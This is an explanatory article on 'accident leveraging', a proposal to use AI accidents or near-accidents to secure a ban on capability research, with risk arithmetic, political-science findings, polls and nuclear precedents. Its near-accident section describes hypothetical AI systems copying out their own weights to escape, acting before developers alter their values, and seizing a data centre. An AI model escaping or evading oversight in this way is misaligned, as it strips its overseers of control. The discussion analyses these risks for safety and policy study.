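# Accident leveraging: using an AI accident to win a ban on AI development

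## What accident leveraging is and what it claims

Accident leveraging is a proposed strategy for protecting humanity from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The idea is that when an AI system causes or nearly causes serious harm, people who fear more powerful systems should use the event to obtain a legal ban on developing them. The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne named the strategy in *AI Survival Stories* (2025). They contrast it with accident prevention, which aims to make AI accidents rarer or less harmful and includes most technical research on AI safety and much AI regulation.

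The proposed ban would apply to capability research, which aims to make AI systems able to do more, and not to research that aims to make them safe. The proposal is a small part of a paper mainly about the probability that AI destroys humanity. It follows from taking seriously one particular way humanity might avoid destruction, so the paper's larger argument needs to be explained first.

### Two premises and four survival stories

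As Cappelen and colleagues set it out, the case for regarding AI as a threat to humanity has two premises: AI systems will keep improving until they are extremely powerful, and if they become extremely powerful, they will destroy humanity. "Extremely powerful" means having the capabilities needed to threaten human survival. "Destroy" covers extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and a loss of autonomy so deep that people can no longer make meaningful choices. It does not cover a world in which AI systems hold political power but leave people much freedom in their personal lives. The time frame is a few thousand years, so a safeguard that works for fifty years would cover little of it.

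Writers on the subject have usually described how a catastrophe might come about and then asked how likely each step was. Cappelen and colleagues go the other way. Vredenburgh, in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), describes their method as starting from the assumption that powerful AI will destroy humanity and then reasoning about the outcomes in which something saves it. For humanity to survive, at least one premise has to be false, and Cappelen and colleagues find four main ways for that to happen, which they call survival stories:

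- Technical plateau: scientific barriers keep AI systems from becoming extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans research into extremely powerful AI.
- Alignment: extremely powerful AI systems exist, but their goals give them no reason to destroy humanity.
- Oversight: extremely powerful AI systems exist and some have destructive goals, but people can reliably detect and disable them.

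Cappelen and colleagues doubt all four. They think a technical plateau is unlikely because once AI systems reach roughly human ability, they can work on improving AI, and each improvement speeds up the next. They also argue that the danger doesn't depend on superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability in nearly all intellectual work), since millions of human-level systems in charge of weapons and large parts of the economy might be dangerous enough. Some critics reply that current methods will never produce real planning, or that developers will run out of human data to train on. Cappelen and colleagues answer that such problems may slow progress over decades but are little evidence of what will happen over millennia.

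Alignment is a lower bar than one might expect, since an AI system only has to leave humanity alone to meet it. Even this is difficult, because most goals require resources that people also want, and human attempts to control AI systems give those systems a reason to resist. An AI system that ignored humanity and left for space would also be of no use to the company that built it, so the company's engineers would build another that they could put to use.

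Oversight can fail because every safety device depends at some point on something fallible, such as a human supervisor or an off switch, and small risks add up over a long enough period. If the chance of disaster is one in a thousand each year, independent of other years, the chance of avoiding disaster for a thousand years is about 37%.

A ban avoids these difficulties but faces political ones. It does not depend on a law of nature that makes powerful AI impossible, and if it holds, there are no dangerous systems to align or monitor.

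### What a ban would require

A prohibition meant to protect people for thousands of years has to be an equilibrium, an arrangement that no party gains by leaving. Cappelen and colleagues consider several places to draw the line. Governments might permit today's systems and forbid anything stronger, such as artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly human ability across the board, but that line is fuzzy. They might forbid machine learning altogether, on the ground that the danger begins with its optimisation algorithms. At the extreme, they might outlaw programming languages. For enforcement, Cappelen and colleagues look to treaties like those against chemical weapons, taboos like the one against human cloning, and controls on the specialised chips that developers need to train large models. These chips are scarce and very hard to manufacture.

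Sterri and Skjelbred, who criticise accident leveraging in *Automation and Its Discontents*, published in the same journal, count a temporary moratorium as a ban if it buys time for safety research. Governments would have to commit to much less than a prohibition lasting millennia. But a pause also achieves less by itself, because it saves people only if alignment or oversight has become workable by the time it ends.

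A ban of either sort faces three obstacles. One is that people do not agree that AI threatens their existence. Cappelen and colleagues quote Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, who told an interviewer in April 2024 that states have forced whole industries to do what they wanted in wartime because everyone understood that there was an emergency. With AI, he said, "we don't have an emergency".

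Another is temptation. Advanced AI promises large rewards to the companies and governments that build it, and many engineers want to build it for its own sake. As people work AI more deeply into their private lives and economies, they will find it harder to refuse the next advance, and Cappelen and colleagues warn of points of no return.

Finally, developers are in a race. The winner may gain enormously, while the risk each developer creates falls on everybody. A company or state that drops out gives up its chance of winning, and its rivals go on creating risk. Companies and states may therefore fail to agree on a ban even if they all believe that AI is too dangerous.

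### How accidents are supposed to help

Cappelen and colleagues see at least three routes past these obstacles. The first is reflection. After long public debate, the major governments might conclude that extremely powerful AI is too dangerous to build. Cappelen and colleagues offer the end of chattel slavery as a possible precedent. They also describe a less high-minded version, in which the people in charge ban AI because it threatens an order that favours them. The second, stranger route is persuasion by AI, in which future systems talk humanity out of building their successors. Here they cite Peter Salib, who has argued that AI systems will not want to improve themselves. In the third route, AI accidents lead to a ban.

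An accident might settle the disagreement about danger because, after enough harm, people who had dismissed the risk as speculation may come to believe in it. The claim about the race depends on how governments coordinate. When several parties want to agree on a common course but have many to choose from, they tend to converge on one that stands out to all of them, which economists call a Schelling point after Thomas Schelling. An accident could create such a point, because if a particular capability caused the harm, every government would see that capability as the natural thing to ban.

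Cappelen and colleagues don't claim that an accident would give comparable help against temptation, and it is hard to see how it could. A type of system that made money the day before a disaster can still make money the day after. The accident may lead people to give the danger more weight against the profit, but the profit remains, and if dependence on AI deepens every year, the temptation will be stronger after a late accident than after an early one. The help with the race is also limited. A Schelling point lets parties who already want a joint ban settle on the same ban, but one of them could still gain by secretly breaking it.

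### The definition

Cappelen and colleagues define accident leveraging as a strategy in which people who work on AI safety try to make "a given accident (or near accident)" more likely to lead to a ban on research into AI systems that might prove dangerous. "Given" means that the strategy concerns what people do after an accident or near accident has happened. Whether an event would be useful for this depends a lot on its size, on how clearly AI caused it and on whether engineers could easily fix the fault.

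Sterri and Skjelbred read the proposal as advice to allow accidents and then make use of them. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025) replied in *AI Survival Stories - Responses to Critics* that "nothing in our proposal supports causing accidents to happen". They explained that they wanted more resources put into getting from an accident to effective policy. Their reply makes clear what people following the strategy should do after an accident, but not how they should regard safety work beforehand. They had raised that question themselves with the story of a safety device that saves a city, and so prevents a disaster that might have served as a warning and saved everyone.

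Sterri and Skjelbred point out that social movements have long argued over the general idea behind accident leveraging, though as far as they know, nobody had applied it to existential risk from AI before. Socialists have asked whether welfare reforms pacify workers who would otherwise demand a different economic system. Opponents of animal farming ask whether better conditions for the animals make a practice they think should end seem more acceptable.

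### Earlier talk of warning shots

People who worry about AI usually call the event itself a "warning shot", meaning a harmful or nearly harmful AI event, short of an existential catastrophe, that could persuade people to act against a larger danger. Early arguments about AI risk often left no room for one. *Preparing for a Warning Shot*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site where many people discuss catastrophic risks, describes the earlier assumption that the situation would go fairly quickly from seeming fine to being lost. The post says this assumption now seems weaker, partly because AI abilities have turned out to be so uneven.

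When Cappelen and colleagues introduce the accident route, they cite *Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI Warning Shots* (2022), a post on the same forum by a user called NickGabs. NickGabs examined the partial meltdown at a Pennsylvania nuclear power plant in March 1979, and the public alarm that followed, for hints of how Americans might respond to an AI accident. NickGabs reasoned that neither voters nor officials took existential risk from AI very seriously, and that abstract arguments were unlikely to change this but a visible accident might. To turn public alarm into good law, NickGabs thought, campaigners would need allies and, perhaps most importantly, concrete policy proposals ready in advance, because regulators who lacked technical knowledge would otherwise write ineffective rules.

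NickGabs acknowledged that the evidence was limited. It came from a single case and about 50 hours of research and writing, and the post's probabilities were based more on prior belief than on the history of Three Mile Island. NickGabs was also thinking of regulation, and even suggested that campaigners might do better to press AI developers for voluntary rules than to press the government for laws. Cappelen and colleagues apply the idea to a far larger demand, a lasting ban on a whole line of research. One accident that led to a reorganised regulator gives little reason to expect such a ban, so the case for accident leveraging needs a wider set of precedents. One possible source is a catalogue by the research group AI Impacts of past "warning signs" that campaigners used to promote policies, which rates the harm in each case and lists the policies that resulted.

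Some of those who most want AI development to stop dislike this way of talking. Elmore (2025), in *The myth of AI "warning shots" as cavalry*, objects to allies who tell her they just have to hope for warning shots. She calls this a fantasy of winning support without effort and answers that "Regulation cannot be written in blood alone." The 2026 post *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*, written by people who favour an immediate halt to work on more capable AI, concludes that quite plausibly no warning shot will bring an appropriate response. Both posts are aimed at people who wait. Accident leveraging isn't idle waiting, because it takes work that may have to start well before the accident. But it still depends on the accident, so any doubt about whether a useful one will ever come counts fully against it.

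### The arithmetic

Cappelen and colleagues treat the four survival stories as layers of protection, after the "Swiss cheese" model of accidents, in which every layer has holes and a disaster happens only when something passes through all of them. Let T, C, A and O stand for the success of technical plateau, cultural plateau, alignment and oversight. The chance of catastrophe, which people in the field call P(doom), is then

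P(doom) = P(not T) × P(not C, given not T) × P(not A, given not T and not C) × P(not O, given not T, not C and not A).

Each estimate assumes that the earlier layers have failed. To estimate how likely oversight is to fail, for example, one has to imagine a world that already contains extremely powerful AI systems with dangerous goals.

The authors then work out the result for several imaginary people. One of them, the "cultural plateau fan", has more faith in a ban than in anything else and gives technical plateau a chance of .05, a ban .3, alignment .2 and oversight .1. The chances of failure are therefore .95, .7, .8 and .9, and

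.95 × .7 × .8 × .9 = .4788,

or 47.88%. Now suppose that accident leveraging raised the chance of a ban from .3 to .4 and changed nothing else:

.95 × .6 × .8 × .9 = .4104.

The chance of catastrophe falls by a seventh, to 41.04%. For other people, the effect of the same ten points depends on what they think of the other three layers. The table applies the formula to four of the paper's characters. Its last column adds ten percentage points to each character's chance of a ban.

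| Character | Technical plateau | Ban | Alignment | Oversight | P(doom) | P(doom), ban 10 points likelier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | .1 | .1 | .1 | .1 | 65.61% | 58.32% |
| Cultural plateau fan | .05 | .3 | .2 | .1 | 47.88% | 41.04% |
| Alignment fan | .1 | .2 | .5 | .4 | 21.6% | 18.9% |
| Moderate optimist | .5 | .5 | .5 | .5 | 6.25% | 5% |

The improvement is worth more than seven points for the pessimist but little more than one for the moderate optimist, so people who expect engineers to solve alignment have less reason to work toward a ban.

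Cappelen and colleagues use the model mainly to show how much confidence it takes to dismiss the danger. Someone who gives the two plateaus together an 80% chance still has a 20% chance of living in a world with extremely powerful AI, and can keep the chance of catastrophe under 5% only by being at least 75% sure that alignment or oversight will work there. The model does this job well. It is much less use for fixing a number, because errors multiply along with everything else. A person who puts every layer somewhere between .05 and .25 ends up with a chance of catastrophe anywhere from about 32% to 81%. (The preprint of the paper gives 24% for the lower figure, but .75 multiplied by itself four times over, .75 × .75 × .75 × .75, comes to .316.)

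The comparison between 47.88% and 41.04% also assumes that accident leveraging "changed nothing else". Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, gives a reason to doubt this. He imagines a warning shot that turns humanity towards a ban, so that funding for AI research dries up. Powerful AI still arrives, but later and mostly through its own self-improvement, when the methods for controlling it are out of date. The failed ban has then made oversight less likely to work. For the cultural plateau fan, this could not cancel the gain, because even with no chance of oversight the result would be .95 × .6 × .8, or 45.6%, still below 47.88%. For the alignment fan, the whole benefit of the extra ten points would disappear if the attempt at a ban cut the chance of oversight from .4 to about .31. Cappelen and colleagues note that anyone choosing between strategies should compare the chance of catastrophe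 under each, which means estimating side effects of this kind.

Another objection is that the list of stories leaves out some ways humanity could survive. *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe* (Dung, 2025) describes a world with many superhuman AI systems, some or all of them at odds with human goals, in which none can take over because the others would stop it. Humanity survives even though nobody oversees these systems in any normal sense. Leaving out such a story means missing a chance of survival, so the method gives an upper bound on the risk. The traditional method starts from specific ways things could go wrong and gives a lower bound, because it can miss some disasters. Dung recommends using both, which also helps catch errors, since at least one estimate must be wrong if the lower bound is above the upper one.

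Cappelen and colleagues concede in principle that their figure is an upper bound. They doubt that it is far too high, because they think their stories cover most of the plausible ways to survive, if oversight includes AI systems that keep other AI systems in check. Adding a category for unknown stories would not settle the matter, because the figure would depend on what the category contains, and nobody has grounds for preferring one resulting number to another. Grossi starts from the moderate optimist's 6.25% and shows that a 50% chance of rescue by some unknown story would halve it to 3.125%, while four such stories, each with a 50% chance, would reduce it to 0.39%.

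The true chance of catastrophe could exceed the bound, which allows for missing stories but not for overly hopeful estimates of the listed ones. Grossi's example is that people would probably rely on AI to supervise AI. Such oversight fails if alignment has failed, so the moderate optimist should perhaps give oversight a 25% chance of success instead of 50%, which raises the chance of catastrophe from 6.25% to 9.375%.

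The largest unknown for accident leveraging is the ten-point improvement itself, which is assumed for illustration. The chance of getting a ban through an accident is the chance that a suitable accident happens multiplied by the chance that a lasting ban follows it. The strategy aims to raise only the second chance. If there is a 50% chance that a suitable accident ever happens, campaigners would have to raise the chance of a lasting ban after it by twenty percentage points to raise the overall chance of a ban by ten.

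## Which accidents could lead to a ban

Cappelen and colleagues name three features that affect whether an accident would lead to a ban: how large it is, how clearly an AI system caused it, and whether a small change to the system would have prevented it. After a real accident, people who stood to lose from a ban would dispute all three.

### How much harm

A very small accident is unlikely to stop AI research, but if an AI system killed half of humanity, the survivors could plausibly ban AI for good. Between these extremes, the number of deaths is a poor guide to whether a ban would follow. Cappelen and colleagues point out that air pollution kills roughly seven million people a year and cars over a million, yet cars keep getting bigger and governments have not banned polluting devices across the board.

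An accident may be more likely to lead to a ban if it disrupts people's own lives. The 2026 post *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* compares two cyberattacks. In 2015, hackers cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, but the attack made little lasting impression outside the security community. In 2021, criminals held the billing systems of the American fuel supplier Colonial Pipeline to ransom. They did no physical damage, but the company suspended its pipeline, drivers panic-bought petrol, and the White House stepped in.

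An accident can also be too large to lead to a ban. A ban needs governments that can still pass laws, monitor chips and negotiate with each other. Sterri and Skjelbred expect support for a ban to grow with the severity of accidents only until the accidents cause chaos and panic, and they warn that a near-existential accident might come too late for anyone to rein in the technology. Even if society did not collapse, a severe pandemic might leave governments with no attention to spare for AI policy while AI companies carried on at almost their usual pace.

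Nearly everyone would accept that a disaster had killed people, but many could still argue that the deaths didn't justify a ban. The columnist Timothy Garton Ash thinks even an AI disaster as bad as Hiroshima would probably not make people protect themselves, according to Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets*. The article objects that he looked to elites and treaties for restraint and overlooked the public.

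### Whether AI gets the blame

Some disasters, such as pandemics, are very hard to trace to AI. Scientists still disagree about where Covid-19 and the 1918 influenza came from. Even if they traced a new virus to a laboratory, they would have to show that its makers had relied on AI. The best evidence might be an AI company's record of its users' conversations, but the company may have deleted the relevant ones, particularly if its filters never flagged them. A careful attacker would split the work among several accounts and models, or use a model that nobody monitors. Even a company that had the evidence might prefer to keep quiet, since a ban could hurt it.

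Cyberattacks can leave clearer evidence of AI use. When attackers broke into nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026, the speed of the code changes showed that they were using AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks on their own.

Even when nobody doubts that AI was involved, people may blame whoever used it. *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book about the dangers of superintelligence, describes a hypothetical terrorist who uses AI to make a devastating bioweapon. AI companies might reply that the danger was always AI in the wrong hands, and that they must now be allowed to rush ahead with AI for pandemic defence. If a hostile state used AI to shut down another country's power grid, the public would probably direct most of its anger at that state. Cappelen and colleagues therefore advise people who want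 to leverage accidents to hold the whole AI industry responsible and to resist a focus on a few bad actors.

The public may not even agree on what happened. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises the worry that algorithms now give each political group a different picture of reality. Whether people accept a finding that AI caused a disaster could then depend on their party.

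### Whether the fault looks fixable

A company can admit that its system killed people and still argue that the right response is to fix it. Cappelen and colleagues expect people to be constantly tempted to blame accidents on human error, or to think that engineers can remove whatever feature caused the harm. Sterri and Skjelbred expect those who profit from AI to describe a malfunction that kills a few people as a "fixable technical glitch". That description will sometimes be right. If engineers find a specific bug and the corrected system no longer malfunctions, that is a fair argument against banning a whole line of research.

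People who already worry about AI may also prefer a repair to a ban. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction from AI?* (Charbel-Raphaël and cozyfractal, 2024) asked readers of an online forum what kind of event would change enough minds. One reader saw little hope, replying that most people trust some scheme for making powerful AI safe, and that an accident would mainly move them to a different scheme, with few committing to stopping AI research.

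This condition conflicts with the hope that an accident will single out one capability for every government to ban. If one capability clearly caused the harm, the company can offer to remove or restrict it and keep developing everything else. If the harm came from something more general, such as a tendency to pursue goals that nobody chose, a patch is less convincing, but governments also have no obvious capability to ban. The most useful accident might expose a specific fault that had come back after a repair or that rival companies' systems shared.

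### Near-accidents

A near-accident that hurts nobody might also lead to a ban. Cappelen and colleagues describe a case in which an AI system almost causes something horrible, people narrowly stop it, and the high chance that they might have failed persuades humanity to impose a ban. A near-accident avoids the problem of size because the threatened harm can be enormous while governments remain intact.

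Such events are plausible if AI systems sometimes attempt things they cannot finish. *Preparing for a Warning Shot* suggests that a system may act before it is strong enough to succeed if it expects its developers to change its values, and that a system with very uneven abilities may overestimate itself. A reader of Charbel-Raphaël and cozyfractal's post suggested an example in which an AI system starts copying out its own weights (the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it behaves) without knowing about an extra layer of security, and its developers catch it. The attempt would show technical skill and a clear intention to escape.

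Another reader doubted that this would impress a government. Officials who had not followed the arguments about AI might conclude that something odd had happened and that the company had dealt with it. Near-accidents in general have this serious weakness. In each one, the safeguards or something else prevented a disaster, so a company can present the event as proof that its methods are adequate. The public also has to rely on experts to judge how close the disaster came, and the experts may disagree.

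There is a little evidence that experts might respond more to a discovery than to a disaster. Charbel-Raphaël and cozyfractal cite a study from the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock that brought together people who disagreed about AI risk. Its sceptics put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1%. They would raise this to 1% if evaluators found an AI system that could copy itself and avoid being shut down, but only to 0.25% if AI incidents escalated until they had killed 100,000 people or done more than $10 billion of damage.

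Charbel-Raphaël and cozyfractal see inertia in these numbers. Another explanation, raised in the discussion of their post, is that the sceptics expected a disaster to provoke a strong public reaction that would make later disasters less likely. If so, their small change of mind is compatible with thinking that a ban would probably follow. The study measured views on danger, not on whether governments would act.

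Developers could also demonstrate a dangerous ability openly, in a controlled setting where nobody is at risk. Cappelen and colleagues mention the possibility of faking an accident, though deceiving the public raises its own ethical problems.

### Size against likelihood

Small accidents are likely but probably wouldn't lead to a ban, while large ones might lead to a ban but are less likely to happen. Cappelen and colleagues say that the overall chance depends on both sets of probabilities. Written out, it is

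P(ban through an accident) = the sum, over all sizes, of P(size) × P(ban, given that size),

where "size" means the size of the largest accident before the point of no return, so that exactly one row of the table below comes true. All the probabilities in the table are invented, to show how the calculation works.

| Largest accident before the point of no return | Chance | Chance of a ban if so | Product |
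|---|---|---|---|
| Small | .6 | .01 | .006 |
| Medium | .3 | .1 | .03 |
| Large | .05 | .5 | .025 |
| None | .05 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | | .061 |

In this example, the chance of a ban through an accident is about 6%, and medium accidents account for half of it. If good preparation by campaigners doubled the chance of a ban after a medium accident, from 10% to 20%, medium accidents would contribute 6 percentage points and the total would rise to 9.1%. Doubling the chance after a small accident would raise the total to only 6.7%. Even if preparation made a ban certain after a large accident, the total would be 8.6%, because large accidents are rare.

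Preparation adds three percentage points here, compared with the ten assumed earlier for the "cultural plateau fan". If that person's chance of a ban rose from 30% to 33%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 47.9% to 45.8%. With other numbers, the effect could be much larger or close to zero. The example shows why the best accident to prepare for is not necessarily the one most likely to produce a ban.

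### Which events come closest

*Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* lists eight criteria for a successful warning shot, which go beyond size, cause and fixability. The event must be likely, and it must happen while governments can still respond. It must be sudden, make a strong impression, and surprise people enough to make them reconsider their beliefs. People must see AI as the cause, whether or not it was. The event must turn them against further AI development, which the post calls backlash. Finally, a well-formed policy must be available, with advocates in a position to promote it. The post doesn't assess events on this last criterion because it depends little on the type of event.

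| Event | In its favour | Main doubts |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic caused with the help of AI | Shocking, sudden and unexpected | Hard to trace to AI; people may want more AI for medical defence; governments may be overwhelmed |
| AI in military command | Already in wide use | Secret and gradual; armed forces see benefits |
| Armed robots facing soldiers or civilians | Frightening to watch; partly happening already | People may get used to them, or blame the police and manufacturers |
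| Much better software for military drones | May startle security officials | May look like ordinary progress; invites investment |
| AI-aided attack on vital infrastructure | Disrupts daily life; AI's role may be easy to detect | Widely expected; people may want AI for defence, or blame a foreign enemy |

Backlash against AI is the most useful addition to Cappelen and colleagues' conditions, because an accident could be large, clearly caused by AI and impossible to fix, and still lead to more AI development. Ukraine's General Staff credits robots with reducing casualties among its personnel by up to 30%, and a public that hears this may want robots for its own army. Governments may also want an ability more the more dangerous it is. After Anthropic disrupted a largely automated hacking campaign in 2025, it argued that the same abilities that made its AI model Claude useful to the attackers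 also made it crucial for defence.

The post bases its pessimism on a narrow set of five cases, and in all of them the harm or the shock comes from people using AI for their own purposes. It leaves two other cases for later work: an AI system caught trying to escape, and one that succeeds. Yet those events fit the conditions of cause and fixability best, because there is no human attacker to blame and the fault lies in what the system was trying to do. The post also urges people to stop waiting for warning shots, so the weak cases suit its argument.

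Charbel-Raphaël and cozyfractal call a warning shot convincing if it leaves more than half of policymakers wanting to stop AI development. They distinguish the point of no return from extinction, since humanity might pass that point without noticing and live happily for a while. A warning shot has to be convincing and come before the point of no return, and they fear that few events would meet both conditions. One researcher told them that an AI system taking control of a data centre would change his or her mind, but they thought that would probably be too late.

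Which accidents count depends on who the policymakers are. A reader interested in national security thought that officials would care less about an AI system copying its weights than about one that designed new weapons of mass destruction or broke into vital infrastructure. The same reader warned that such events would make it harder to argue for measures aimed at AI systems with harmful goals of their own. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* also warns that officials might simply want the new weapon. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a list of research questions, still leaves open which events would matter to which decision-makers.

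### Focusing events and policy windows

Political scientists have studied for decades why some disasters change the law and others do not. Much of this work starts from John Kingdon's 1984 book on how issues reach the American government's agenda. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) summarises his model as three "streams" that mostly run separately: the problems competing for attention, the policies people offer as solutions, and the politics of the moment, such as the national mood and which party holds power. When all three come together, a policy window opens, and people who have been promoting a policy get a chance to have it adopted.

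An accident mainly affects the stream of problems. Kingdon called a crisis or disaster that draws attention to a problem a focusing event. In *After Disaster*, a 1997 book on earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, the political scientist Thomas Birkland defined a potential focusing event more precisely, as a sudden and relatively rare event that causes harm or reveals the possibility of future harm. His definition also requires that the harm falls, or could fall, on a particular place or community, and that policymakers and the public learn of the event at virtually the same time.

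A near-accident can meet this definition because an event only has to reveal a possible future harm. It does not qualify if a company keeps it secret or tells only the government. Slow harms do not qualify either. DeLeo and colleagues conclude that even Covid-19 was not a focusing event in the classic sense, because it developed over months and experts had expected something like it.

Birkland says "potential" because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention an event will draw, so an event that meets a list of conditions still isn't guaranteed to get a reaction. An objection posted with Elmore's essay against relying on warning shots is that people define a warning shot as whatever event convinces them, so saying that a warning shot would convince them is circular. Criteria such as suddenness and attribution avoid this problem because an observer can check them before knowing how people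 react.

Attention to an event often doesn't change policy. DeLeo and colleagues give the example of school shootings, which dominate the American agenda but don't often change policy, partly because the opposing sides flood the debate with their own accounts of the problem. Many laws passed after disasters just give more money to existing programmes. Birkland's *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (2019), a conference paper he described as work in progress, argues that events can break a deadlock or speed up an existing trend but do not create new policies by themselves. If so, an AI accident would most likely lead to more of whatever AI policy governments were already moving towards, and to a ban only if they were already seriously considering one.

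Delay helps opponents of a ban. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, found that after an event some groups try to widen the issue and others try to contain it. His later paper describes how people who want to contain an issue can slow the process until the alarm fades and attention turns to the drawbacks of acting. Careful investigation can also cause delay. Campaigners need proof that AI caused the harm and that a simple fix would not be enough, but an inquiry that takes two years to establish this may report after the chance to win a ban has passed.

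The invented calculation above counts only the largest accident. DeLeo and colleagues report evidence that single events tend not to open windows, which open instead as people gain experience of a problem over several events. A run of small AI accidents might then be far more likely to lead to a ban than the .01 in the table. But *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* predicts that people will get used to a series of gradually worsening cyberattacks. Small accidents are the most probable kind in the example, so the total depends heavily on whether people learn from repeated accidents or get used to them.

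### What surveys show

The most direct test would describe an AI accident to a randomly chosen group of people, then compare their support for a ban with that of people who weren't told about it. Searches turned up no experiment of this kind. The closest is *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke, 2024), which studied deception rather than accidents. In June 2024 it randomly assigned 1,985 Americans to four groups. One group read about election campaigns that used AI to deceive voters, two read about more ordinary uses in campaigns, and the last read nothing. Of those who read nothing, 29% agreed that governments should immediately stop and forbid powerful AI for the time being, compared with 38% of those who read about deception.

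A second experiment, with 4,451 Democrats, Republicans and independents, named the party responsible for the deception. The party lost no significant support, even among its opponents, but reading about the deception again increased support for halting AI. The increase was significant among Democrats whichever party was named. This is some evidence against the fear that people will blame the user instead of the technology, but it is weak because voters have reasons to forgive their own party that they don't have to forgive a terrorist.

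The nine-point rise may be a poor guide to the effect of a fatal accident, because the stories that Jungherr and colleagues used involved deliberate deception and no deaths. They note that short written descriptions may understate the effect of vivid images and weeks of news coverage. Their experiments also did not test whether the effect lasts, which matters for a ban that would need support for generations.

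Ordinary polls cannot show how an accident affects support for a ban, because they do not compare people who have heard of the accident with similar people who have not. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) found that 67% of 1,509 American adults favoured a temporary pause on AI that could outperform humans at most tasks, until stronger regulations were in place. After the AI accidents of July 2026, the firm Data for Progress found that 68% of more than 1,300 likely voters supported a bill to pause advanced AI and prohibit superintelligence, according to the news site Common Dreams. The similarity of the two figures does not show that the accidents had no effect, because the pollsters asked different questions of different groups.

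The wording of a question can easily make a bigger difference than the nine points in the experiment. Large majorities support a pause when a pollster offers it alone, but AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between a ban on more powerful systems and mandatory safety and security standards, and they preferred the standards by 66% to 21%. The poll took place in June 2026, just before the July accidents, so it shows the preference that campaigners for a ban then had to overcome.

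## What past disasters did to other technologies

Cappelen and colleagues find some encouragement for accident leveraging in history. They write that the Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships, that Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima made it much harder to build nuclear reactors, and that Covid-19 led to calls for a global agreement on pandemics. They offer these only as possible precedents and say that how accidents shape policy still needs careful study. Most of the precedents are weaker than they look, because the technology was already in decline or governments responded with measures short of a ban.

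### Three Mile Island

Nuclear power is the best-documented case. Cappelen and colleagues find it incredible that nobody has built an American nuclear plant from scratch since the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, given that the accident injured no one.

This claim was already out of date when their paper appeared in 2025. The US Energy Information Administration's *Plant Vogtle Unit 4 begins commercial operation* (2024) records that two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia entered service in 2023 and 2024. Axios' *Plant Vogtle nuclear reactor starts commercial operations* (2024) calls them the first reactors built from scratch in the country in more than 30 years. (Watts Bar 2, which entered service in 2016, doesn't count as "from scratch" because its builders had stopped work on it for many years.) Reading "plant" as a whole site would exclude the new reactors, since Vogtle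 already had two, but those two also started up after the accident, in 1987 and 1989.

In fact, American utilities opened dozens of reactors after Three Mile Island. They had ordered them earlier, and what ended in 1979 was the ordering. The yearly figures in the Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003* add up as follows:

| Years | Reactors ordered | Orders cancelled | Construction permits | Operable reactors at the end |
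|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971–74 | 129 | 16 | 49 | 55 |
| 1975–78 | 13 | 37 | 46 | 70 |
| 1979–82 | 0 | 48 | 2 | 78 |
| 1983–86 | 0 | 16 | 0 | 101 |
| 1987–90 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 112 |

Utilities ordered 42 reactors in 1973 and 2 in 1978, so about 95% of the fall to zero came before the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. Of the 124 reactor cancellations recorded up to 2003, 53 had also happened by the end of 1978. After the accident, orders went from about three a year to none, and cancellations rose by about a third. Construction permits dropped more suddenly, from 13 in 1978 to 2 in 1979, but some drop was bound to follow the earlier fall in orders.

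Utilities had many reasons unrelated to safety to lose interest in nuclear power. Growth in American energy use fell from 7% a year to 1% or 2%, according to the *Abridged History of Reactor and Fuel Cycle Technologies Development*, so the country needed fewer new power stations of any kind. The trade magazine POWER reports that in the early 1970s the industry was struggling with financing, state certification and competition from coal. *Nuclear Power in the USA*, published by the industry's trade body, the World Nuclear Association, attributes the long gap in construction largely to cheap gas and delays in earlier projects.

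The accident did bring much stricter regulation, which may have kept the industry from recovering when conditions improved, but the United States never imposed a national ban. In 1976, three years before the accident, California barred new plants until the federal government approved a way to dispose of the waste. When utilities tried building reactors again, their main problem was cost. The Vogtle reactors came into service about seven years late and cost more than $30 billion instead of the expected $14 billion, and utilities in South Carolina abandoned two reactors of the same design in 2017.

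Three Mile Island therefore helped keep an already weakened industry from recovering, which is much easier than stopping an industry whose customers want more of its product every year.

### Chernobyl

The disaster at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, was far worse. On 26 April 1986 explosions destroyed a reactor and started a fire that released radioactive material for more than a week. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* reports that 3,110 square kilometres were contaminated badly enough to require evacuation. The emergency response and clean-up involved more than 500,000 people and cost an estimated $68 billion in 2019 prices.

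After Chernobyl, the share of Finns with a positive view of nuclear power quickly fell from 35% to 22%. Swedish voters elected the anti-nuclear Green Party to parliament for the first time in 1988. Mehic (2020) found in *The Electoral Consequences of Nuclear Fallout* that people in municipalities with more fallout were more likely to vote for the party, even after he adjusted for earlier views on nuclear power. But the Kennan Institute, a research centre on the former Soviet Union, observes that countries closer to Chernobyl seem to have been less put off by the accident. Ukraine went on to get more than half its electricity from nuclear power.

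Few governments responded by banning nuclear power. Italians voted against it in referendums in 1987, and Italy closed its last reactors in 1990. Elsewhere the usual response was to improve safety. Engineers upgraded the other Chernobyl-type reactors instead of closing them all, and governments promised to notify each other of accidents whose effects might cross borders. GZERO Media (2026) notes that world nuclear capacity kept growing, though more slowly.

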